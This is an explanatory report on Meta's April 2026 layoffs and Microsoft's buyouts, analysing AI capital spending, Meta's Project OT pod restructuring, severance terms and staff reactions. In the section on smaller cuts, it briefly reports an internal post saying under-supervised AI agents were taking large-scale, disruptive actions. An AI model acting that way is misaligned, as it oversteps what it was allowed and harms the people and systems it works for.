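# The April 2026 job cuts at Meta and buyouts at Microsoft, and the AI spending behind them

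## Meta, Microsoft and the cost of AI before 2026

On 23 April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, told staff it would lay off about 10% of them, roughly 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. The same day Microsoft offered its first voluntary buyouts, to about 7% of its US employees. *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) described both moves as efforts to streamline the companies and offset their spending on artificial intelligence (AI).

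People disagree about why the companies cut jobs. The replacement explanation is that AI now does the work. The funding explanation is that the companies wanted to free money for AI spending. The pretext explanation, which critics often call "AI washing", is that they made the cuts for ordinary business reasons and gave AI as the public justification. A single layoff could have more than one of these causes, and telling them apart requires some accounting and some history.

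### A server and a salary

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The company spreads this cost over the years it expects to use the asset, and the share it charges against profit each year is called depreciation. Operating expenses are running costs, such as pay, which the company charges against profit in full in the period they arise. Free cash flow is the cash a company generates from operations minus its capex, so capex reduces it in full when the company spends the money.

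Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and pays an employee $100 a year. It expects the server to last five years, so it records $20 of the price as an expense each year.

| | Effect on profit, year 1 | Effect on free cash flow, year 1 | Effect on profit, each of years 2 to 5 | Effect on free cash flow, each of years 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | −$20 | −$100 | −$20 | $0 |
| Salary | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

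Now suppose the company dismisses the employee to pay for servers. This year's profit rises by $100, which is enough to absorb a year's depreciation on $500 worth of servers. Cash also rises by $100, but that buys only one server. So in the first year the same job cut looks five times as large beside AI spending if one counts profit as it does if one counts cash. The difference is one of timing, since over five years the missing salary frees $500 in cash as well. (The example leaves out tax, severance pay and the server's electricity.)

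Managers estimate how long servers will last and can revise that estimate. In its annual report for the fiscal year to June 2025, Microsoft put the life of its computer equipment at two to six years. At the start of 2025, Meta raised its estimate for certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. Meta (2025) expected the change to lower its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion, without changing what it had paid for the equipment.

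Some AI spending is not counted as capex. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that it would both build its own computing capacity and contract with outside cloud providers. Payments to those providers are an operating expense and reduce profit immediately, as salaries do. Meta also pays its employees partly in shares. The $20.4 billion that Meta (2026) charged for share-based pay in 2025 lowered its profit without taking cash out of its operations, so cutting a job that pays heavily in shares raises free cash flow less than it raises profit.

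### Layoffs, buyouts and open roles

In a layoff, the employer removes the job and the worker has no say, but usually gets severance pay. Severance raises the company's costs before the layoff lowers them. Meta's severance and other personnel costs from its restructuring came to $1.17 billion in 2023, according to Meta (2024), and the savings began only as workers' pay stopped. The core of the package in Meta's first big layoff was sixteen weeks of base pay, which a company recovers about four months after it stops paying the worker.

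A worker offered a buyout can refuse it and keep the job. Fortune (2026) reported that such offers appeal to people who already want a change, weak performers who fear dismissal, and people confident of finding another good job. The last group is awkward for an employer, which can choose whom to invite but not who accepts. The payments are an operating expense, like severance, but the company does not know their total or how much it will save until workers have responded.

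When a company cancels an open role, no employee loses a job, though applicants are disappointed and a team goes without a colleague it expected. The company pays no severance, and its current wage bill stays the same. It saves money it had planned to spend, so the saving appears against the budget, not against last year's accounts. Only the layoffs in Meta's April 2026 cuts, about 8,000, would therefore take people off the payroll. Adding the cancelled roles gives 14,000, which is how much smaller the workforce would be than Meta had planned.

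### Meta shrinks and hires again

Before November 2022, Meta had frozen some hiring but had not announced layoffs. ZDNET's *Mark Zuckerberg memo* put its headcount at 87,314 on 30 September 2022, 28% more than a year earlier. That November, founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (2022) that the company would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce.

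Zuckerberg explained that he had wrongly expected the growth of the Covid pandemic to last, when people moved their shopping online and Meta's revenue surged. By 2022 online commerce had returned to its earlier trend, the economy had weakened, competition had grown and Meta had lost some of the data it used for advertising. "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that," he wrote, as quoted in DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff*. He mentioned AI as a spending priority rather than a reason for the cuts, listing the company's "AI discovery engine" with advertising and the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, as areas where Meta would now concentrate its money.

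More cuts followed in 2023, which Zuckerberg named the "year of efficiency". Until then, Meta had been increasing its headcount by 20% or 30% every year, according to Fortune (2024). Meta cut more than 21,000 jobs over the two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta cuts 10% of staff, cancels 6,000 open roles* (2026), which means around 10,000 were cut in the second year. At the end of 2023, Meta had 67,317 employees and reported that the layoffs were complete.

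Meta's purchases of property and equipment also fell, from $31.4 billion in 2022 to $27.3 billion in 2023, so the first wave of layoffs came with a general cutback. In 2026 the company would cut staff while sharply increasing its investment.

Meta's workforce grew again after the cuts, although Zuckerberg had promised that the leaner structure would be permanent. Headcount rose by 10% in 2024, to 74,067, and by 6% in 2025, to 78,865, which *Meta cuts 10% of staff* (Pash, 2026) gives as the last figure reported before the April announcement. In two years Meta had added about 11,500 people, more than half of the roughly 20,000 by which its headcount had fallen between September 2022 and the end of 2023. At the beginning of 2024 Meta told investors to expect a shift towards more expensive technical roles, and a year later it named infrastructure, generative AI and making money from its apps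 among the areas where it was adding technical staff.

Meta's revenue grew 72%, from $116.6 billion in 2022 to $201.0 billion in 2025. At the end of 2025, the company still employed about 8,400 fewer people than it had in September 2022.

### Microsoft hires while it cuts

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from 1 July to 30 June and is named after the year in which it ends. Its layoff totals here are for calendar years, while its spending figures are for fiscal years.

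Joseph Phillips, a Seattle University economist interviewed in *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026), put Microsoft's workforce at about 144,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. On 30 June 2025, the end of fiscal 2025, Microsoft had about 228,000 full-time employees, 125,000 of them in the United States. Its total workforce had grown 58% in about six years.

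Over the same period the company cut 10,000 jobs in January 2023 and about 15,000 during calendar 2025. *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive* (Edwards, 2025) reports that 6,000 of the 2025 cuts came in May and about 9,000 in July. The 2025 cuts therefore fell in two fiscal years, and the count of 228,000 predates the July cuts. Microsoft said it wanted fewer layers of managers and simpler products, procedures and roles. It did not say that AI had taken over the work, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had recently said that AI tools were writing up to 30% of the company's code.

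Microsoft did not face the shortage of money that Meta had feared in 2022. Its net income in the quarter before the July cuts was $25.8 billion, 18% more than a year earlier. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors on the company's July call that headcount at the end of June 2025 was "relatively unchanged" from a year earlier, despite the May layoffs (Microsoft, 2025). Phillips says of the whole period that "they have been hiring while they have been laying people off." Layoff totals therefore give a poor idea of how the size of Microsoft's workforce changed.

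### What the companies spent, and on what

Each company's filings give its capex, depreciation and operating cash flow. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Meta reports its free cash flow; Microsoft's is calculated here by subtracting its spending on property and equipment from its operating cash flow.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (calendar years): capital expenditure | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
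| Meta: depreciation and amortization | 11.2 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Meta: free cash flow | 43.0 | 52.1 | 43.6 |
| Microsoft (fiscal years to 30 June): additions to property and equipment | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
| Microsoft: depreciation, amortization and other | 13.9 | 22.3 | 34.2 |
| Microsoft: free cash flow | 59.5 | 74.1 | 71.6 |

(Amortization is the equivalent of depreciation for assets that are not physical, such as software.)

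The two capex rows cover different periods and treat finance leases differently. Microsoft's 2025 column ends in June, six months before Meta's. Finance leases are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta's capex includes the principal it repays on them each year, while the Microsoft row includes only cash paid for property and equipment. The capex figure Microsoft quotes to investors includes the full value of a lease on the day it begins. For April to June 2025, that figure was $24.2 billion, compared with $17.1 billion in cash.

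Most of Meta's capital spending went into servers and the buildings that house them. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, a table from the company's annual report, lists its property and equipment at original cost. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, servers and network equipment rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion, buildings from $47.1 billion to $55.6 billion, and construction in progress from $26.8 billion to $50.5 billion. Not all of this spending was for AI. At the start of 2025, Meta expected most of the year's capital spending to go to its core business, the apps and the advertising that brings in almost 98% of its revenue, with generative AI as the other reason for the increase.

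Microsoft made similar purchases. In the quarter to June 2025, it spent more than half of its capex on assets that it expected to generate revenue for 15 years or longer. Most of the rest went on servers, with both ordinary processors and the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Microsoft rents much of its computing power to customers through Azure, its cloud service, which passed $75 billion in annual revenue in fiscal 2025. Meta, by contrast, has to recover the cost of its servers chiefly by selling more advertising or charging more for it.

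The strain first appeared in free cash flow. Meta's operations produced $24.5 billion more cash in 2025 than in 2024, but its capital spending rose by $33.0 billion, so its free cash flow fell by $8.5 billion in a year of record revenue. Microsoft's free cash flow also fell in fiscal 2025, by about $2.5 billion, even though its operations produced $17.6 billion more cash than the year before.

Meta had deducted much less of this spending from its profit. Its depreciation and amortization rose by only $3.1 billion in 2025, partly because it now assumed its servers would last longer. A company begins to depreciate an asset only when the asset is ready for use, so the $50.5 billion of unfinished construction had not yet reduced Meta's profit through depreciation. When Meta forecast in January 2026 that its capex would rise again, to at least $115 billion for the year, it had yet to deduct most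 of the cost of what it had bought in 2025.

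## January to April 2026: Meta plans a smaller workforce built around AI

In January 2026, Zuckerberg and Meta's other top executives held their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii and made a plan to rebuild the company's teams around AI. They called it Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Most of the details became public only on 26 August 2026, three months after the layoffs, when Reuters published Katie Paul's investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Until then, employees and investors had to infer the plan from executives' public remarks, some smaller job cuts and two leaks to the press.

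Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and on conversations with more than 20 people with inside knowledge of the company, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. Many outlets summarised the story, but they relied on her evidence and so don't independently confirm it. Meta's response is a better check. The company confirmed that Project OT existed and that it had planned two waves of restructuring, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. It also confirmed the story's most startling number, a 60% cut, but disputed what that number meant.

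### Small teams before Project OT

Meta had begun testing the team design before the retreat. In 2025 Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started a pilot with five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. The pods were to use AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks, while Meta's product teams normally planned in six-month cycles. In the post announcing the pilot, quoted in Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, Archibong compared it to the fast break in basketball, which "lets you take more shots – and better ones." He wanted to explore more ideas at lower cost, which Meta could have done with its existing staff.

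Chief data officer Alex Schultz and head of product Naomi Gleit travelled to Asia in 2025 and admired how startups had built their organisation charts around AI, according to three people familiar with the trips. Meta also commissioned research into how AI startups were organised. Gleit, however, told Reuters that she had spent a lot of time in Meta's own Singapore office, that its practices had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", and that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up.

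By October 2025, an internal post called the "AI-Native Playbook" was encouraging other teams at Meta to adopt the pods. The design was therefore at least three months old when the executives met in Hawaii. In January they added a company-wide programme that included job cuts.

The startup example supports the pilot better than it supports the cuts. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, agrees that engineering teams at startups are getting much smaller, but points out that those companies did this by growing slowly, without mass layoffs. Meta planned to shrink its teams within a year by dismissing and reassigning people. A new company with a team of four also never had to take over the knowledge of sixteen other people who used to run the same product.

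### How a team becomes a pod

Under the playbook, Meta would replace a product team of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". Business Insider reported that Meta told staff it expected engineers in the pods to do design work when a project needed it.

Meta would then remove the layers of middle managers. Each pod would report directly to the head of its unit, who would oversee 30 to 50 people. A pod lead would run the daily work but have no formal authority over the others. One internal announcement called this a "village approach". TechSpot cites an internal post by an employee who had been put in charge of a pod without a manager's training or access to managers' tools, including those for rating staff.

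AI was supposed to take on some of the coordination. "Agent-assisted analysis" would help set a pod's priorities each day. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.) Human-resources staff and "AI systems" would support unit heads. Meta declined to tell Reuters what those systems were, but it said that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions.

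A hypothetical unit of 60 people shows how this affects jobs. The unit has four teams of 15, each including its manager, under a unit head who is not counted in the 60. Each new pod would have four members, the middle of Meta's range.

| | People in the unit | Teams or pods | Formal managers, including unit heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 4 teams of 15 | 5 |
| Pods, with nobody leaving | 60 | 15 pods of 4 | 2 |
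| Pods, with the unit cut by 60% | 24 | 6 pods of 4 | 1 |
| One pod in place of each team | 16 | 4 pods of 4 | 1 |

If everybody stays, the unit needs two heads, because 60 people are too many for one. The four team managers go back to building products or leave. No other jobs disappear, so pods alone save little money. The saving depends on how much work Meta expects each pod to do.

An internal presentation obtained by Reuters compared "traditional" teams with "AI-native" ones, and Gergely reads it as showing three to five people doing the work of 10 to 20. If Meta literally replaced each old team with one such pod, the unit would shrink from 60 people to 16, a cut of 73%. Depending on team sizes, the cut would range from 50%, if five people replaced ten, to 85%, if three replaced 20. The 60% cut in Meta's scenarios is therefore towards the low end of the range its diagram implied.

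A unit of 24 would also be too small to need its own head. Under Meta's limits, one person could oversee two such units, 48 people in all. One manager would then replace the ten in the two old units.

Gergely objects to such small teams partly because engineers take turns being on call to repair failures, and he thinks a healthy rota needs at least six of them. In a pod of five, if one person is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an urgent appointment, two people are left to do everything. Several pods could share a rota, but then engineers would have to repair systems they had not built and might not understand. He accepts that a small team can decide faster and waste less time on communication, particularly if its members are very experienced.

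By June 2026, at least 11 Meta units, including engineering and research teams, had introduced some version of the pods. An Applied AI unit that Meta set up in March was to have one manager for every 50 staff, according to LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026).

### The 60% scenarios and Meta's reply

Two people told Reuters that, in planning exercises, executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Besides layoffs, Meta could shrink teams by offering people jobs in new units, closing open roles, and pushing out employees it considered poor performers. The invented unit would lose 36 positions, but some might already be vacant, and some of the people in the others would still work for Meta.

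Meta planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive projected that the layoffs would be at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut around 25% of its staff. Meta employed 78,865 people at the end of 2025, so a 25% cut would mean about 19,700 layoffs, almost two and a half times the 8,000 it announced in April. Zuckerberg called off the November wave the night before the May layoffs, and Meta says it had not yet worked out how many people that wave would affect. Gergely guesses that Meta intended to lay off 30% to 40% of the whole company.

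Meta told Reuters that it had asked some teams to examine the possible effects of "redeployments, open role closures and cuts". It added, "we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise", and said nobody had assumed it would. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports the rest of Meta's reply, which said that several major units were outside the exercise, that the scenarios always included the option of moving people to other work, and that Meta never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce. The company declined to name the teams involved.

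Most of Meta's reply is compatible with what Reuters reported, which was a 60% cut to many teams, not to the whole company. The human-resources projection does not require a company-wide 60% cut either. If the affected teams had shrunk by 60% entirely through layoffs, they would have needed to hold about 42% of Meta's staff to produce a 25% layoff overall. If some of those people had been redeployed, the teams would have needed to hold more. Meta's point about redeployment also has some support, since it later moved about 7,000 people into AI work in the same week as the May layoffs. But Meta could call the plan a scenario and still intend to carry out a large part of it, and the planning documents already assigned months to the two waves.

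The documents support the replacement explanation more strongly than anything Meta had said in public. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee it. However, the executives were planning to cut jobs based on a forecast that AI would be able to do them, which is weaker support for that explanation than evidence that AI was already doing them.

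The same plan also supports the funding explanation. Meta described Project OT as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas such as producing training data for AI models. TechSpot reports, citing people familiar with the planning, that Meta intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers. Human resources also had a tool for identifying "Irreplaceable Talent", with a hypothetical category of "10X Performer". Part of the money was therefore to go from one group of employees to another rather than to data centres. Somebody laid off under Project OT could have lost the job both because an executive expected AI to do it and because Meta wanted to spend the salary on someone else.

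### What Meta told investors in January

Zuckerberg described the general idea publicly in the same month as the retreat. On 28 January, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that 2026 would be the year AI started "to dramatically change the way that we work". He said Meta was "flattening teams" and that projects that once needed big teams were starting to be "accomplished by a single very talented person". He presented this as a way to get more done and attract talented people, and his prepared remarks did not mention job cuts.

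Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, mostly because engineers had adopted AI agents that write code. She said output had risen 80% in a year among the heaviest users of AI coding tools, and she expected the growth to accelerate in the following half-year.

These gains were large, but much too small for a 60% cut, so the boldest scenarios depended on improvements that Meta had yet to see. A team that loses 60% of its people has to raise output per person by 150% to produce as much as before. With the average gain that Li reported, a team could lose about 23% of its engineers without producing less. With the gain of the heaviest users, it could lose about 44%. Even those figures are generous, because Li did not say what she was counting as output, and an engineer can write much more code without finishing more products.

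Li also told investors that she expected the business to generate enough cash to pay for its infrastructure in 2026, though Meta would look for opportunities to borrow as well. This counts against the idea that Meta had to dismiss people to keep building data centres, but it may still have wanted lower costs elsewhere to protect its profit.

### Smaller cuts, and rewards for using AI

Meta had begun laying off more than 1,000 people in Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, on 13 January, before the call. That was roughly a tenth of the division's 15,000 or so employees, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026). The division had lost more than $70 billion since 2021. A spokesperson quoted in KTVU's *Meta cuts over 1,000 jobs in major metaverse retreat* (2026) said Meta was moving some of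 its investment from the metaverse to wearable devices and would reinvest the savings in wearables.

None of the three explanations fits these layoffs very well. Nobody at Meta claimed that AI was doing the headset teams' work, and the company planned to spend the savings on wearables, not data centres. Many of those wearables are glasses with an AI assistant, so AI was part of the reason in a loose sense. But a company dropping one product to fund another would probably have cut the same jobs without any change in how its engineers work.

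Meta then made more cuts in sales and recruiting. By mid-April it had laid off thousands of people in the United States and abroad in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026). The "first wave" of Project OT was therefore not Meta's first round of layoffs that year.

Employees who remained were under pressure to use AI. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, cites a March New York Times column in which Kevin Roose named Meta among the companies urging staff to use as much AI as possible. Meta was rewarding heavy users. People called the practice "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of text, by which AI companies measure use. Pearl compares it to valuing a marksman by the number of bullets fired. A manager can raise token use quickly, but it is weak evidence of whether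 a team could do the same work with fewer people.

Some engineers saw problems with AI while Meta was still preparing the May layoffs. In an internal post in March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" connected with the growing volume of AI-generated code. Another post, in April, said that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute."

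### The leaks of March and April

On 13 March, Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of the company. Based on Meta's headcount at the end of 2025, that would be at least 15,800 people. Their three sources said Meta had not set a date for the layoffs or decided their final size. Two said top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning cuts.

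Five months before the investigation, sources inside Meta were already giving a mixture of the funding and replacement explanations for the cuts. They said Meta wanted to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure and was preparing for AI to make workers more efficient. Meta had said that it would invest $600 billion in data centres by 2028, and it had offered some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over four years. But it had abandoned the release of the largest version of its Llama 4 model the year before, and its new model in development, Avocado, was performing below expectations.

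Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that this was "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches." Given what Meta confirmed in August, "theoretical" was defensible, since the company was still comparing scenarios, but "speculative" was harder to justify. Senior leaders had been told to plan for cuts, and Meta made the first ones two months later.

Meta's leaders largely avoided discussing the report with ordinary employees, most of whom had heard nothing official about the restructuring. According to a talking-points document that Reuters saw, executives told senior managers to prepare their staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI. Employees had reason to expect worse, because in February the payments company Block had cut nearly half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had said openly that AI tools let a company do more with smaller teams.

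In April, Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026) cited three sources who said that Meta would begin layoffs on 20 May and lay off more people later in the year. One of them said the first round would affect about 10% of the workforce, or close to 8,000 people. Meta declined to comment.

Reuters published this report on Friday 17 April, though some accounts say 18 April. The Reuters story is dated 17 April, and Bloomberg was already citing it at 10:01 p.m. UTC that day. A copy republished in Malaysia is dated 18 April, but it was already Saturday morning there when Bloomberg's item appeared.

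The 10% cut was half the minimum that Reuters had reported in March, but it covered only the first round. The sources said Meta had not settled the date or size of the later cuts, although planning documents that Reuters saw afterwards pointed to November. They added that executives might still change their plans as they watched how AI's capabilities developed. Meta's 2022 job cuts had come after its growth stalled and its share price collapsed, whereas this time it had just earned $60 billion in a year.

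## 23 April 2026: Meta announces 8,000 layoffs

Meta confirmed the layoffs six days after Reuters reported their date and rough size. Chief people officer Janelle Gale confirmed both details in a memo of about 350 words, sent to employees on the morning of Thursday 23 April. Bloomberg published *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) at 10:35 a.m. California time. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* that a Meta spokesperson had confirmed the text of the leaked memo.

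### The numbers in the memo

Gale wrote that Meta was making changes that would "result in us laying off around 10% of the company on May 20". The full text, in Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026), doesn't include the number of people. The 8,000 in most headlines is a rounded 10% of Meta's workforce. Ten percent of the 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 is about 7,900. By the end of March headcount had fallen to just under 78,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, and 10% of that is about 7,800.

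Meta would also close "about 6,000 open roles", equal to almost 8% of its existing workforce. Gale did not say which teams the roles were on. Some may have been replacements for people who had left, so we can't infer from the number how much Meta had planned to grow. She also did not announce a hiring freeze, and Meta could still open new positions in higher-priority areas. But the closures left people who were about to lose their jobs with fewer chances of finding another one inside the company.

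Meta's November 2022 layoffs were larger than this round both in number and as a share of staff, with more than 11,000 people, or about 13%, laid off. Some reports wrongly called the 2026 round the largest in the company's history, possibly because they added the 6,000 open roles to the 8,000 layoffs. Nobody held those roles, and Meta also extended a hiring freeze in 2022. SiliconANGLE correctly described the new cuts on the day as the largest since those of 2022 and 2023.

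The 8,000 layoffs were also broader than the cuts in between. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *Meta to cut 8,000 jobs, 10% of staff*, recall that in 2025 Meta cut about 5% of its staff, whom it called its "lowest performers", but planned to refill many of their jobs. Earlier in April 2026 it had announced about 700 more layoffs in Reality Labs, the headset division. Gale announced cuts across the company and did not present them as a judgement on performance, writing that Meta would lose people who had made "meaningful contributions".

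In her memo, Gale did not tell employees which teams would shrink, how managers would choose who left, or whether there would be another round later in the year, as Reuters' sources expected. She wrote that the work on the changes had taken place over "the last few weeks", although executives had been planning a smaller workforce since January. She may have meant only the detailed preparations for May, but she did not explain that the layoffs were part of a year-long reorganisation.

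### "The other investments we're making"

Gale said the cuts would help Meta operate "more efficiently" and "offset the other investments we're making." She did not say what the investments were, and the memo does not contain the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

Meta's memo referred to "the other investments", which Bloomberg, in its first sentence on the memo, replaced with "its heavy spending on artificial intelligence". Later that day, Wagner and Ford wrote more carefully that Meta had "alluded to its AI spending".

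They had good reason to read it that way. Meta had forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. It had also bought AI startups, including Manus and Moltbook, and was paying heavily for researchers. A week after the memo, Zuckerberg told employees that the layoffs were about capital spending and not AI productivity, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*. But "AI spending" is a little too narrow, because in January Meta had attributed the rise in capital spending to its "core business" as well as to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI research group.

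Ruwitch also mentions two jury verdicts against Meta earlier in the year, one in New Mexico over the sexual exploitation of children and one in Los Angeles over a young user's mental health. The penalties could reach $375 million in the first case, and the jury awarded $6 million in the second. Together they come to less than 0.3% of the top of the capex forecast, which is too little to explain the layoffs.

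The memo therefore supports the funding explanation, but Gale wrote only that the savings would help "offset" the investment, not that they would cover all of it or that Meta was short of money. In November 2022, Zuckerberg had blamed disappointing revenue for the layoffs. He was also reviewing infrastructure spending and believed that Meta could keep its infrastructure advantage "while spending less." In April 2026, revenue was growing by more than 20% a year, and Meta was cutting staff while spending more on infrastructure.

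Gale did not claim that AI would do the work of the people leaving. "More efficiently" could include that, but she called the cuts part of a "continued effort", and Meta's earlier efficiency drive had little to do with AI. In 2022 it meant smaller budgets, fewer perks, less office space and fewer people. Jack Dorsey had been much blunter about AI at Block two months before.

Her silence is weak evidence of what Meta's executives believed. They had spent the winter planning small teams that would rely on AI agents, and Zuckerberg had hinted as much to investors in January. Employees had a more recent reason to suspect that Meta wanted to automate their jobs. Just before the memo, a report revealed that Meta planned to record their keystrokes and use the data to teach AI models how people work with computers, according to Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026).

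The omission is also a problem for at least the simplest version of the pretext explanation. A company that wants to pass off ordinary cost cutting as progress in AI has to mention AI, and the memo was an obvious place for Gale to do it. A critic could answer that she didn't need to, because Meta had talked about AI for months and every journalist would make the connection. But the memo's only justification besides efficiency was the cost of other things Meta wanted to buy.

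### What 28 weeks of severance meant

Meta promised US employees 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of employment. For someone with six years at the company, that is:

16 + (2 × 6) = 28 weeks

This is a little over half a year's base salary. It excludes future share grants, which are a large part of many Meta employees' pay.

The figure included pay for the notice period. Meta's 20 May email to US staff, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV published in full, set severance at 16 weeks of pay plus two weeks for each completed year of service, "minus your notice period". During that period, employees did no work and lost access to Meta's systems, but kept their full salary and benefits.

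The length of notice depended on where somebody worked. In the Seattle area the jobs would end on 22 July, nine weeks after the email, according to LayoffTracker's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), a copy of the company's filing with Washington State. In New York they would end on 20 August, about 13 weeks after it, according to LayoffTracker's *Meta* (2026). The formula then works out as follows, in weeks of base pay:

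| Completed years at Meta | Total | Washington State: notice pay + severance | New York: notice pay + severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 16 | 9 + 7 | 13 + 3 |
| 6 | 28 | 9 + 19 | 13 + 15 |
| 12 | 40 | 9 + 31 | 13 + 27 |

The total is the same in both places, but the split between notice pay and severance matters. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York State requires 90, so Meta would have had to keep most of these people on the payroll for much of that time anyway. A new recruit in New York received only about three weeks' pay beyond the notice period. Employees also had to sign a separation agreement to get the severance. But they kept any shares that vested before their final day, so a longer notice period could be worth more than the salary paid during it.

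Meta promised to pay the premiums for laid-off employees and their families to stay on its health plan for 18 months, compared with six months of health costs in 2022. Under COBRA, a US law, people who lose a job can usually stay on their former employer's plan, but they may have to pay the whole premium themselves. The formula for severance pay was the same as in 2022.

Block's severance package was 20 weeks' salary plus one week per year of service, and six months of health cover, according to The American Bazaar. That is more pay than Meta's formula gives people with less than four years of service, but less than it gives those with more than four. Someone with six years would have received 26 weeks' salary from Block and 28 from Meta, which also offered an extra year of health cover.

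Gale also promised help with finding a new job and "immigration support for those who need it". Many foreign employees in the United States rely on an employer to sponsor their visa, and once the job ends they have a limited time to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. The date their employment formally ended could therefore matter more to them than the size of the payment. By 20 May, the promised support consisted of general guidance on a website and the contact details of an assigned law firm. Packages outside the United States would be "similar" but vary with each country's rules.

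### Four weeks of not knowing

When Zuckerberg announced layoffs in November 2022, he told employees that everyone would soon get an email about their own position. This time, employees had to wait from 23 April to 20 May to learn about theirs. Gale acknowledged that this left everyone with "nearly a month of ambiguity which is incredibly unsettling."

All employees had to live with the possibility of losing their jobs, though only about one in ten would. Someone on Blind, an app where technology workers post anonymously, called the wait "28 days of hell". Another user asked how colleagues were motivating themselves, and one replied that they were doing things they could put on a résumé. The Free Press Journal also quotes a post by an employee who was angry that a colleague with two children had left a stable job to join Meta.

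Reactions under Gale's own post were lighter, perhaps because people had to sign their names. Employees joked and posted pictures of elephants, because management had finally addressed the "elephant in the room". They also asked what would happen to their share grants and whether Meta would restrict travel. The Times of India's *Employees on Meta's internal forum after company announces thousands of layoffs coming* cites two employees interviewed by Business Insider. One felt some relief that the rumours had been confirmed. The other was "a little stressed about making impact in the next month".

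That second employee's worry was reasonable. Gale had written that Meta was "still working through the details", so people could not tell whether managers had already chosen who would go or whether a good month might save them. Resigning was also unattractive, because an employee with six years' service who left in early May would have given up a possible 28 weeks' pay and the chance of keeping the job.

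These posts and interviews are too few to show how 78,000 people felt, and Blind probably attracts the unhappiest. But Gale acknowledged at an internal meeting in April that the coming layoffs had hurt morale, and said Meta was trying to make a "shitty" situation "the best version possible", according to The American Bazaar.

Meta had reason to expect this. When it announced layoffs well in advance in March 2023, an expert told Fortune (2023) that productivity would drop after job cuts anyway and that announcing them early made the drop last longer. Announcing early also created a security risk. In 2022 Meta had cut off departing staff from most systems the same day because they had access to so much sensitive information, but in 2026 thousands of people who were about to leave kept that access for four more weeks.

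Gale cited the leak as the reason for announcing the layoffs despite these drawbacks, and wrote that Meta would normally have preferred to "nail down more details" first. The company could have stayed silent, but employees already knew the date and the 10% figure from Reuters, and Wagner and Ford report that staff had been worrying about job cuts for much of the year. Silence would have kept them anxious without telling them what severance they would get. Meta could also have brought the layoffs forward, but it had not finished preparing them. Confirming the news early was probably the least bad choice once the story was out, though it did not shorten the wait.

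The four-week wait did not reduce anyone's severance package, because the notice period began with the individual email on 20 May. Employees received their normal pay until then and at least 16 weeks' pay afterwards.

### Shares and investors

Meta's shares were down more than 2% on Thursday afternoon. They rose 0.61% to $663.18 on Friday morning (RTTNews, *Meta Shares Regain Ground During Morning Trade After Layoff Reports*), which was less than a third of what they had lost.

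Meta's share price that Thursday does not show whether investors liked or disliked the layoffs. The whole US market slipped from record highs that day as Tesla's shares fell and oil prices rose, according to the Associated Press. Investors had also known about the likely 10% cut since the previous Friday, so the main news for them was the closure of the open roles.

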